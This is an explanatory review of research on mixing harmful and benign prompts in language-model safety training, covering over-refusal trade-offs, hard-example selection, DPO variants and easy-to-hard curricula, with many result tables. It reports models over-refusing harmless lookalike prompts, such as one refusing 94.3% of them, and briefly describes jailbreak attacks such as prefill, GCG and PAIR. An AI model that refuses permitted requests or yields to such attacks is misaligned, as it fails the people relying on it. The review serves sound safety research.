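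Training began with a short round of SFT to teach the reasoning format, using 1,000 harmful prompts and several answers to each from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. RL followed, with harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, from a second safety dataset called Aegis, and from attacks that Kim and colleagues ran against their own model to find its weak points. The pool of harmless prompts was half ordinary instructions and half prompts they call ambiguous, which came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts that language models had rewritten to be benign but still seem toxic.

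The reward for an answer depended on whether the prompt was harmful. For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. The answer received a reward of 1 if its highest score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. For a harmless prompt, a general model of answer quality set the reward, which also served to discourage refusals. Any answer without properly marked reasoning received no reward.

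The safety reward helps to explain why training on harmful prompts alone had failed. Any harmless text earns full reward, so a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could respond with a stock refusal, an irrelevant remark that cocktails are sweet, or nothing at all, none of which requires reasoning. Adding harmless prompts made reasoning necessary again, and the model carried it over to the harmful prompts. The model reasoned for longer as the share of harmless prompts increased.

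Kim and colleagues plotted the resulting models' resistance to attack against their willingness to answer benign XSTest prompts. They averaged resistance over four jailbreak methods applied to HarmBench requests. A higher harmful share made the TARS model more resistant but also made it refuse more often, and because of this trade-off no single share is best.

Without the ambiguous prompts, the models refused more benign prompts at about the same level of safety. Kim and colleagues saw this difference at harmful shares of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It makes sense that the choice of benign prompts would matter most when the training data is mostly harmful, because it then includes few benign prompts.

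They also tried using the quality reward instead of the safety reward for harmful prompts. The resulting models fell on nearly the same curve but covered a shorter stretch of it. Using separate rewards gave developers a wider range of settings, including safer ones.

Raising the share of harmful prompts helped much less with other training methods. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts and a similar amount of compute for SFT and a variant of DPO, and neither made the model much safer. With a harmful share of 0.5, the TARS model resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks in which it completed its reasoning properly, compared with 73.0% for SFT. RL without written reasoning also did better than SFT with written reasoning. A ratio that suits one training method may therefore not suit another. All of these results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and larger models might respond differently.

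The prompts in the first SFT stage were all harmful, yet the model refused fewer benign prompts after it than before, contrary to the usual warning about harmful-only data. Kim and colleagues credit the low learning rate and the variety of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's answers probably helped too, since they were not all refusals. When asked for the best way to beat up someone bigger, it gave advice on facing such a conflict. Harmful prompts are less likely to cause blanket refusal when the right answer varies than when it is always the same refusal.

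### How much of the training data should be about safety

The first published experiments varied the share of safety data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models, describes adding safety data in steps to a large body of helpfulness data. Answers to risky prompts became much safer, and helpfulness scores stayed about level. False refusals became more common as the safety data grew. Even with all of the safety data included, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but false refusals were far more frequent on a set of borderline prompts.

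In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three open models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2% to 5% of the total) made the answers substantially less harmful without lowering scores on general tests. With 2,000 (9%), the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave an overcautious answer to more than half of 50 benign XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few examples resembling these prompts. They also found that models trained on harmful questions ("How do I...") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models trained on such instructions or on an even mix of both.

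Later evidence supports their suspicion about lookalikes. Safety data made up 40% of the full WildJailbreak mixture, over four times the share that led to excessive refusals in Bianchi and colleagues' study, but the model trained on this mixture refused only 8.8% of benign XSTest prompts. Half of the safety data consisted of benign prompts that resembled harmful ones in wording or form. The two studies used different models, judges and versions of XSTest, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap in refusal rates.

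The studies also seem to disagree about how much safety data is enough, perhaps because they tested different kinds of requests. In a scaling experiment, the WildJailbreak team mixed between 2,000 and 60,000 of their examples with 150,000 general ones. They scored each model by averaging the share of harmful prompts it handled safely and the share of benign prompts it answered. The smallest amount already gave a clear improvement, but the score passed 95% on both plain and adversarial tests only as the amount approached 60,000, or 29% of the total. Bianchi and colleagues tested only plain requests and deliberately left out jailbreaks. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse plain requests, while disguised requests take tens of thousands. Both experiments used a fixed amount of general data, so the number and share of safety examples rose together, and neither result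 shows which mattered.

A large share of safety data does not help if the answers in it are poor. The WildJailbreak team also trained a model on general data plus older public safety sets, including HH-RLHF. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 66.0%, worse than the 59.1% of the model with no safety data. They suggest that the "preferred" answers in those sets were only better than the alternatives, and so made bad targets for SFT.

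### What developers publish

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the most detailed recent disclosure. It lists the prompts used to train a family of fully open models, which includes "Think" models that reason before answering and "Instruct" models that do not. The safety prompts come from three public datasets, including WildJailbreak.

| Model and stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share |
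|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, SFT | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Think, RL | None listed | 104,869 | – |
| Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Instruct, RL | None listed | 171,950 | – |

The tables count prompts by dataset and do not divide them into harmful and benign. Ai2 ran mixing experiments, but the published comparisons report the effect of safety data on general ability and omit attack success and over-refusal. Adding safety data to a small SFT mixture raised a Think model's average score from 39.2 to 40.9 and lowered an Instruct model's from 29.0 to 27.0. Removing the safety prompts from a DPO mixture lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0. A developer could use these figures to check that safety data does little damage to general ability, but not to choose the proportion of harmful prompts.

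Ai2's safety scores for finished training stages show that the share of safety data alone predicts little. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, safety data's share of the prompts doubled between SFT and DPO. Yet the model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, and its refusal rate on the adversarial benign ones fell from 13.1% to 0.4%. This test counts only refusals, so the model may have answered some of the other harmful prompts safely. The preferred answers used in DPO probably also contributed to the drop. Many came from Qwen3 32B, which Ai2 chose for its general quality and which refused only 25.7% of the same harmful prompts.

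In contrast, the Think model's refusal rate on adversarial harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7% when Ai2 extended its RL from 750 to 2,300 steps, with no safety category in the data. Over-refusal on adversarial benign prompts rose from 0.3% to 7.7%. Some of the chat prompts in the RL data came from an older Ai2 collection that included safety prompts, so the data may have contained unlabeled harmful requests.

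Ai2's comparison also includes K2-V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters that refuses almost anything that looks like a jailbreak. It refused 99.6% of the adversarial harmful prompts and 94.3% of the adversarial benign ones. It still had the highest overall safety score, 88.5, of the eight Think-style results at the larger size. That score averages six tests, and the adversarial benign prompts make up only half of one of them.

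Other open projects publish parts of their mixtures. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open Portuguese models, labels 29.1% of its 28,437 preference pairs harmful and the rest harmless. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes an SFT mixture of 5,000 safety and 5,000 general prompts, with all-safety and all-general versions as stress tests. The safety prompts came from WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the instructions for generating answers required a refusal for every safety prompt. If those prompts included any of WildJailbreak's benign ones, the model learned to refuse them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the right safety mixture depended on model size. To reduce false refusals, Meta also collected "borderline" prompts, which closely resembled its adversarial prompts but had helpful target answers.

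OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish what shares of their safety training data are harmful, benign or adversarial. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* noted in 2024 that safety data was closed for every frontier model, even those with public weights, and Kim and colleagues also found little detail about proprietary work on safety reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the largest developers use ratios similar to those that work for small open models.

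### Choosing between two mixtures

When one mixture has a lower attack success rate and another has less over-refusal, the better choice depends on who will use the model and how much each error costs. Let *p* be the share of incoming prompts that are harmful, *a* the attack success rate and *r* the over-refusal rate. If a wrongful refusal costs 1 unit and a harmful answer costs *C* units, the expected cost per prompt is

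$$p\,a\,C+(1-p)\,r$$

Mixture 2, which refuses less but gives more harmful answers, has the lower cost whenever

$$C<\frac{r_1-r_2}{a_2-a_1}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

To use realistic numbers, the table applies the rates reported by López-Ávila and colleagues to 10,000 prompts. Without the paired prompts, their model failed to refuse 8.12% of harmful prompts and refused 32.94% of benign ones. With the pairs, these rates were 12.28% and 4.16%. The table counts every harmful prompt that the model did not refuse as a harmful answer.

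| Harmful share of traffic | Extra harmful answers with the pairs | Wrongful refusals avoided | Break-even cost of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 2,849 | 685 refusals |
| 10% | 42 | 2,590 | 62 refusals |
| 50% | 208 | 1,439 | 7 refusals |

At 1% harmful traffic, the paired data is the better choice unless one harmful answer is as bad as 685 wrongful refusals. Most developers would probably accept one more piece of slanted campaign writing to avoid that many refusals, but not one more set of working instructions for a weapon, so they might want a different mixture for weapons prompts. When half the traffic is harmful, as it might be on a service that attackers target, the paired data is the worse choice if one harmful answer is worse than about seven wrongful refusals.

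The error rates also need to come from prompts that resemble real traffic. López-Ávila and colleagues measured theirs on benign prompts written to closely resemble harmful ones, and most real prompts are much less similar. Suppose that only one benign prompt in a hundred is that close and that both models answer all the others. At 1% harmful traffic, the paired data then avoids about 28 refusals per 10,000 prompts instead of 2,849, and the break-even point drops from 685 refusals to about 7. The paired data could therefore easily be the worse choice in use, even though it looked clearly better on the test set.

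## Deciding how many of the hardest examples to use

Once a developer has scored examples for difficulty, they can make the hardest ones most of the training data, keep them at their natural frequency, or leave them out. Researchers have reported gains both from concentrating on the hardest examples and from dropping them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the best evidence for concentrating on hard examples comes from harmful prompts with safe target answers, while the best evidence for dropping them comes from preference pairs about general helpfulness.

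### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each model, they used harmful prompts that it failed on sometimes but not always (2,388 for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model), and paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers as a fixed target. They built five training sets for each model.

| Training set | Contents | Sequence |
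|---|---|---|
| Hard | The harmful prompts | Hardest first |
| Random | The same harmful prompts | Shuffled |
| Control | An equal number of plain benign prompts | Shuffled |
| Hard-Mixed | The Hard set, alternating one for one with adversarial benign prompts | Hardest first |
| Random-Mixed | The Random set, alternating with the same adversarial benign prompts | Shuffled |

They measured each run halfway through its list, so they compared the hardest half of the prompts with a random half. They stopped there because the remaining prompts in the Hard set were nearly all easy. In the easier half of the 8B model's list, 39% of the prompts had drawn just one harmful answer in 64 tries. They acknowledge choosing this cutoff after looking at the distribution of difficulty.

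The table gives percentages, and lower is better for every metric. Attack success and adversarial over-refusal are measured on WildJailbreak's test prompts, and plain over-refusal is measured on the WildGuardMix dataset.

| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: over-refusal, adversarial | 8B: over-refusal, plain | 3B: attack success | 3B: over-refusal, adversarial | 3B: over-refusal, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
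| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Without benign prompts in the training data, it hardly mattered which half of the harmful prompts a model was trained on. Either half brought attack success close to zero, but also made the models refuse most adversarial benign prompts, which are harmless but look like jailbreaks. Fine-tuning itself explains only a little of this over-refusal. The refusal rate on these prompts rose by 10 points in the 8B control model, which was trained only on benign prompts, and by 61 points in the Hard model.

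The choice of prompts mattered once the benign prompts were added. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half gave 2.8 points less attack success than training on a random half, but 19 points more over-refusal. The 3B model showed the same pattern, and so did both models on WildGuardMix's adversarial prompts. The better choice therefore depends on how bad each error is. If half of the jailbreak-like prompts a service receives are harmful, the random half is better by the 8B figures unless one harmful answer is worse than about 7 wrongful refusals. If only a tenth are harmful, that threshold rises to about 61.

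The 8B model's gains also look weaker on WildGuardMix. Its attack success rate there was 3.2% before any of this training, 2.9% after Hard-Mixed and 4.4% after Random-Mixed. Over-refusal on the matching benign prompts rose from 20.2% to 51.2% with Hard-Mixed and 39.8% with Random-Mixed. The control model with the same amount of training had an attack success rate of 5.0%, so fine-tuning of any kind may have slightly weakened the refusals Meta had trained in. Even so, a developer starting from this model would have gained little or no safety on WildGuardMix in return for many more refusals of benign prompts.

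### Selection, order and strength

The Hard set was also ordered hardest first, so its results mix the effect of selection with the effect of order. Another run on the hardest half in shuffled order would have separated the two. Gupta and colleagues report results only from the halfway point. Results from the end of each list would also have helped, because by then both models would have trained on the same prompts in different orders.

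The contrast in difficulty is also weaker than the names suggest. The hardest half included prompts with failure rates as low as about 9% for the 8B model and 13% for the 3B model. About a third of the prompts in the 8B model's hardest half had a failure rate below 20%. A random half would share about half of its prompts with the hardest half.

Much of the difference may come from the effective proportion of harmful prompts. The 8B model already answered about half of the prompts in the Random set safely more than 90% of the time, and training a model on a safe answer it would probably have given anyway changes it very little. Random-Mixed therefore probably pushed the model less strongly towards refusal than Hard-Mixed did, much as if it had a smaller share of harmful prompts, even though both had the same number.

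A rough calculation supports this. The 8B model's two Random runs had 3.1% attack success and 78.6% over-refusal when all the prompts were harmful, and 7.9% and 30.0% when half were. Linear interpolation between these points gives 6.0% attack success at Hard-Mixed's over-refusal rate of 49.0%, compared with the 5.1% that Hard-Mixed achieved. Raising the harmful share of the random mixture might therefore have recovered about two-thirds of Hard-Mixed's safety advantage. The same calculation for the 3B model gives just over 60%. The real relationship may not be linear, but the remaining advantage is only about one percentage point and comes from a single training run per model and condition, so it is weak evidence that hard prompts teach anything that a larger share of ordinary ones would not.

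### Dropping the hardest preference pairs

Gao and colleagues found the opposite problem in DPO, where including hard examples made models worse. They started from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had undergone SFT but not preference training, and used two general datasets, UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) and a smaller, cleaner one from Argilla (about 7,000). They measured difficulty by validation loss.

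The researchers compared three ways of training: all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to difficult, and only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla data) in random order. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4 points across the four models. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so nearly all of the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs. This experiment separates the effects of order and selection more cleanly than the safety experiment does.

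Gao and colleagues then looked for explanations other than label errors. A model might have been forgetting the easy pairs as it moved on to difficult ones, so they added randomly chosen pairs to every batch of a sorted run. That did not help, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate. They concluded that the hardest pairs were too difficult for the models to learn.

To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to difficult, with ten runs per size. They fitted a curve to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak rose with model size, from 64% for the 3B model to 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. But in a sorted run, a later point also means more training, so a small model might peak earlier because it has trained for long enough, even if the next pairs are no harder. Shuffled runs at several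 cutoffs would show whether difficulty or the amount of training explains the peak. The best share also depends on the dataset, since they kept only half of UltraFeedback for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a developer could not simply copy the Argilla percentages to another project.

The final method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, sorted by difficulty. It raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. But Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 30.4% with standard DPO to 14.5%, partly because the excluded pairs contained much of the mathematics and partly because the model stopped using the required answer format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised the score to 28.6%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, three of the four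 models did slightly worse than with standard DPO.

None of these tests measures safety. The win rates measure how much a judge liked the answers to ordinary requests, and a model's win rate could rise while the model becomes easier to jailbreak. The mathematics result is a reason for caution in safety training, because dropping hard examples can remove a skill concentrated in them. If the hardest pairs in a safety dataset are mostly disguised requests, a model trained without them might reliably refuse plain harmful requests but fail on jailbreaks, as models trained only on WildJailbreak's plain prompts did.

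### Keeping hard pairs but changing the training method

Pang and colleagues argue that hard pairs are still useful, and that the problem is training on them with DPO. The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers grows, even if both answers become less likely. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 5 and that of the preferred answer by 2, the gap grows by 3 and the loss falls, but the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is a particular risk when the two answers are very similar, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. The lost probability goes to other answers, which in safety training could be harmful.

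MixDPO starts with ordinary DPO on the easier pairs, in order of increasing difficulty. It then switches to SFT on the preferred answers of the hardest pairs, which avoids likelihood displacement. In the main version, pairs counted as hard if their rating gap was below 0.5. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate |
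|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO, SFT on the hardest 12% | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, SFT on the hardest 31% | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, SFT on the hardest 50% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

This only partly answers Gao and colleagues. Both groups found that DPO does worse on hard pairs, but they disagree about what to do. MixDPO made good use of roughly the hardest eighth of the pairs. When it treated half of the pairs as hard, the share that Selective DPO discards, it did far worse than standard DPO. The two groups also define difficulty differently, and rating gaps predicted validation loss poorly, so the groups may be counting different pairs as hard.

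It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the content of the hard pairs. Pang and colleagues note that the SFT stage counteracts DPO's tendency towards long answers. Adding this stage, rather than stopping before the hard pairs, clearly improved the length-adjusted win rate but not the unadjusted one. SFT on preferred answers from easy pairs might have had the same effect, but they did not try it. When they instead used the hardest tenth of the pairs for DPO and the next-hardest tenth for SFT, the two win rates dropped to 8.7% and 30.3%. The match between method and difficulty therefore seems to matter, although either change could have caused the drop. MixDPO also did worse than standard DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, winning 16.6% of comparisons against 20.4%.

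The same table casts some doubt on Selective DPO. With the same starting model and dataset, Gao and colleagues had reported a length-adjusted gain of almost 7 points over standard DPO. This table shows a gain only before adjusting for length. The two evaluations used different judges, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers, which may explain much of its success. Pang and colleagues did not test safety either.

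### When hard pairs do better

Qi and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from Gao and colleagues after training only on the hardest 10% of pairs in four general datasets, including UltraFeedback. With DPO, the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback gave a length-adjusted win rate of 18.4%, the same as the full dataset. A random tenth gave 17.5%, so most of the data could be dropped with little loss even without selecting for difficulty. Across the four datasets, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points. It also beat a baseline attributed to Gao and colleagues, but that baseline was limited to 10% of the data, while Selective DPO was designed to keep half.

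One of their tests did involve safety. They trained two-billion-parameter reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, and measured how often each model gave a higher score to the better answer in a safety pair. On all four datasets, reward models trained on the hardest tenth beat those trained on the full dataset, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. Hard pairs may be good for teaching a model to judge safety, but this test doesn't show that a chatbot trained on them would answer more safely.

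The closest evidence for DPO on safety data comes from *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper built preference pairs in several ways from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, for six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one version, the preferred answers came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and the rejected answers came from the model being trained. In another, the model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Across the six models, attacks succeeded an average of 54% of the time after training on the GPT-4o pairs and 14% after training on the models' own pairs.

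The preferred and rejected answers in the GPT-4o pairs were too easy to tell apart. A simple classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues believe the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style and learned little about safety. Across all the versions, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately hard to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate produced less safe models, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

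The source of the answers changed along with the difficulty, so the experiment does not isolate difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested three possible causes on a similar set of pairs, whose preferred answers came from the original dataset. Matching the answers' lengths changed attack success from 51% to 49%, removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and matching their relevance gave 53%. None of these explains the problem. A model may learn better from answers close to its own way of writing, as López-Ávila and colleagues suspected when a similar change reduced over-refusal. The safety test had only 100 prompts. The experiment did not test over-refusal, so some of the safest models may also have refused too much.

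Training on very easy pairs worked well in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though. In the easiest examples from the Argilla data, the rejected answer was full of giggling and other childish asides, and a model that learns only to avoid that style still becomes more helpful. In Wang and colleagues' safety pairs, the shortcut was to recognize which model had written the answer, which has little to do with harm. A developer who drops hard safety pairs should check how a model could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones in the pairs that remain.

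### Whether larger models can use harder data

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, a university course project, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained models to find the answer to a question in a passage. The adversarial passages contained an extra sentence designed to mislead. For a model with only 14 million parameters, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh varied the share of adversarial examples in the training data and measured how often the model's answers were exactly right. The experiment was small and outside safety, so it may not be a reliable guide to the right share for safety training.

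| Adversarial share of training data | Correct, adversarial passages | Correct, ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 54.0% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| 20% | 66.6% | 62.9% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 47.0% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 45.6% | 44.9% |

The small model did best on adversarial passages when adversarial examples made up 20% of its training data, and at 30% or more it did worse than with no adversarial training. A model with 110 million parameters, trained at 20%, improved from 68.9% to 88.4% on adversarial passages and from 85.5% to 90.0% on ordinary ones. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small model lacked capacity and that 20% is the best share at both sizes. But they trained the larger model only at 20%, so its best share is unknown. They also had only 1,779 original adversarial examples. If every mixture used all of them, the 50% mixture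 would have had about a fifth as much data as the 10% one, which could explain some of the small model's decline at higher shares.

Together with the Qwen results, this suggests that harder examples help a model up to a limit set by its capacity, and that a larger model has a higher limit. This is plausible for tasks such as arithmetic or translation, where a small model may be unable to produce or recognise the right answer. The evidence is thin because it comes from three sizes of one model family and a comparison between two much smaller models at a single adversarial share.

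The safety results do not fit the rule well. If it held for harmful prompts, Gupta and colleagues' 3B model should have gained less from the hardest half than their 8B model did. With benign prompts mixed in, the hardest half cut attack success by 3.4 points relative to a random half on the 3B model and by 2.8 points on the 8B model. It also raised over-refusal less on the 3B model than on the 8B model on WildJailbreak (14 points against 19), but more on WildGuardMix (18 against 11). This is only a weak test, because the two models also came from different releases and had different safety training before the experiment.

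A good reason the limit might not appear is that every target in that experiment was a safe answer the same model had already written, so no target could be beyond its ability. Refusing is also a simple response that even a small model can learn to give to very difficult prompts. Gao and colleagues' difficult pairs, in contrast, could require skills the model lacked.

Capacity may matter more for benign prompts. After the same one-for-one mixing, the 3B model refused 52% to 72% of adversarial benign prompts, while the 8B model refused 30% to 51%. Before training, the 3B model had refused no more of them than the 8B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that telling a jailbreak from a harmless lookalike takes capacity. If they are right, a developer training a small model might do better keeping the hard harmful prompts and adding more benign lookalikes. They tried only equal numbers of each,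 so nobody yet knows how many more a small model would need.

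## Ordering examples from easy to hard

After choosing the examples, including how many of the hardest to keep, a developer decides when the model should see each one. Most work on order tests an easy-to-hard curriculum. The best result in safety training comes from Kumar and colleagues. Their method, Staged-Competence, more than halved the share of harmful answers relative to standard DPO, but it also shows the model fewer of the hardest pairs and lets the model move further from its starting point. The one comparison that changed only the order produced about a third of the gain.

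### How the schedules work

The simplest curriculum is fixed sorting, in which the developer sorts the examples from easiest to hardest and trains the model on them in that order. Every example appears equally often, so only the order differs from a shuffled run. Each batch holds examples of nearly the same difficulty, so the model gets no easy examples while it trains on hard ones.

Competence sampling replaces the list with a growing pool. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, gave each example a difficulty rank *d* from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). At step *t* of *T*, a number called the competence, *c*(*t*), sets the share of the ranked examples that is in the pool, and each batch is a uniform random draw from that pool:

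$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

The constant *c*₀ is the share of the data available at the start, which they set at 1%. As the pool grows, each example in it is less likely to be drawn, so a newly added example needs longer to have an effect. They therefore made the growth rate inversely proportional to the size of the pool (*dc*/*dt* = *P*/*c*, for a constant *P*), which gives the square-root formula above. The pool reaches half of the data a quarter of the way through training, 71% at the halfway point and 87% at three quarters.

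In translation, this schedule improved Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, by up to 2.2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. An older type of network gained at most 0.1 points on the largest dataset. Platanios and colleagues point out that Transformers were harder to train. With neither a curriculum nor a carefully tuned learning rate, theirs barely learned to translate on that dataset. Safety training starts from a model that already works, so putting easy examples first may help less.

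*Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) introduced Curri-DPO, which applies a curriculum to preference pairs. Training has three stages, moving from pairs whose answers rank far apart to pairs whose answers rank close together. Within each stage, the pairs are in random order. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

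Like Curri-DPO, Staged-Competence trains in stages with renewed reference models, but it sorts all the pairs by preference alignment margin and splits them into three equal buckets, one per stage. Within each stage, it uses competence sampling, which starts with the easiest 1% of the bucket and expands to the whole bucket by the end of the stage.

### Results on three models

Kumar and colleagues started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training other developers had removed. They trained each model on about 7,400 pairs with five methods and three random seeds. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. All the methods took the same number of training steps, except that on Yi, Staged-Competence made four passes through each bucket instead of five, because a fifth pass slightly lowered the quality of the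 answers.

The main measure was the percentage of harmful answers on three out-of-distribution tests, AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, whose prompts come from different sources than the training data. A simple classifier could tell the training prompts from the test prompts almost perfectly, so the two sets do differ. The table gives the average across the three tests, calculated from the published results. "Curri-DPO" here means three buckets sorted by margin, with random order inside each, because the dataset does not have four ranked answers per prompt.

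| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 92.2 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 84.9 |
| Standard DPO | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Fixed sorting | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Competence sampling | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence had the lowest rate for every model on every test. It also reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9%. On Qwen, the success rate of the prefill attack, which forces the model to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. The GCG attack adds a string of odd-looking text to the request. It found these strings on the original models, before their safety training was removed, so it did not adapt to the newly trained ones.

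The other three attacks (BEAST, PAIR and an adaptive random search) do adapt to each target and are a harder test. Based on the published averages, their combined success rate fell from about 39% to 24%. On Qwen it fell only from about 49% to 40%. These tests used just 40 harmful requests per attack, compared with about 400 for prefill and GCG, so the results are less precise.

Kumar and colleagues' method also worked about as well on kinds of harm that were rare in the training data as on common ones. Harmful answers fell by about 75% in categories with under 5% of the training prompts, such as malware and fraud, and by about 73% in the rest. Kumar and colleagues report that the gain was largest in the rare categories, where the rate of harmful answers fell by 22.2 points compared with 12.1 in the rest, but the rare categories started from a higher rate.

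### What it cost

Staged-Competence slightly reduced general ability compared with standard DPO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores were 2.0 points lower for Llama, 0.9 for Qwen and 3.0 for Yi. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama scored 3.2 points lower, while the other two models scored less than one point higher. Only standard DPO and the full method were compared, so it is unclear which component caused the losses.

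Over-refusal on XSTest was at most 0.3% for Llama and Qwen under either method, and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% for Yi. These results are reassuring for plain benign prompts but are weak evidence about adversarial ones. Most of the training pairs had harmful prompts, and the safe answer was always the preferred one. A method that trains more strongly against harmful answers could easily refuse more benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and Kumar and colleagues did not test for that.

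### Model size, data and existing safety training

The follow-up experiments used one training run per condition. In the first, Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. Staged-Competence beat standard DPO on the out-of-distribution tests by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. On the attacks, its advantage rose from 5 points to about 26 and then levelled off. The share of harmful answers stayed roughly constant with Staged-Competence, so the gap widened mainly because standard DPO did worse on larger models.

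One possible reason is that the training settings were poorly suited to the larger models. Every method and model size used the same learning rate, β and number of passes, which makes the comparison simple but leaves the baseline untuned. If standard DPO undertrained Qwen3-8B, any schedule that changed the model more would look better. The single run may also overstate the method's benefit. It gave a harmful-answer rate of about 4% for Staged-Competence on Qwen3-8B, while the main experiment averaged 13.3% over three seeds with slightly less training data.

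The second follow-up reduced the amount of data. The table again averages the three out-of-distribution tests.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, half of the pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, three quarters | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

Staged-Competence trained on three quarters of the pairs was safer than standard DPO trained on all of them. Kumar and colleagues call this data efficiency, but they did not run standard DPO on the smaller sets, so the result doesn't show whether losing data hurts Staged-Competence less than standard DPO. Qwen's results depended heavily on the amount of data. Because the number of passes stayed the same, smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, so Qwen may have needed more training than some of these runs gave it.

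The third follow-up used BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, to build 45,175 pairs. Staged-Competence reduced harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen and from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. Qwen reached 24.4% with half of these pairs, so the extra data added almost nothing. Standard DPO left Llama with 72.2% harmful answers after training on BeaverTails and 22.2% after training on the smaller, cleaner dataset. For Llama, changing the dataset therefore made a difference of 50 points, compared with 7 or 8 from changing the schedule on either dataset.

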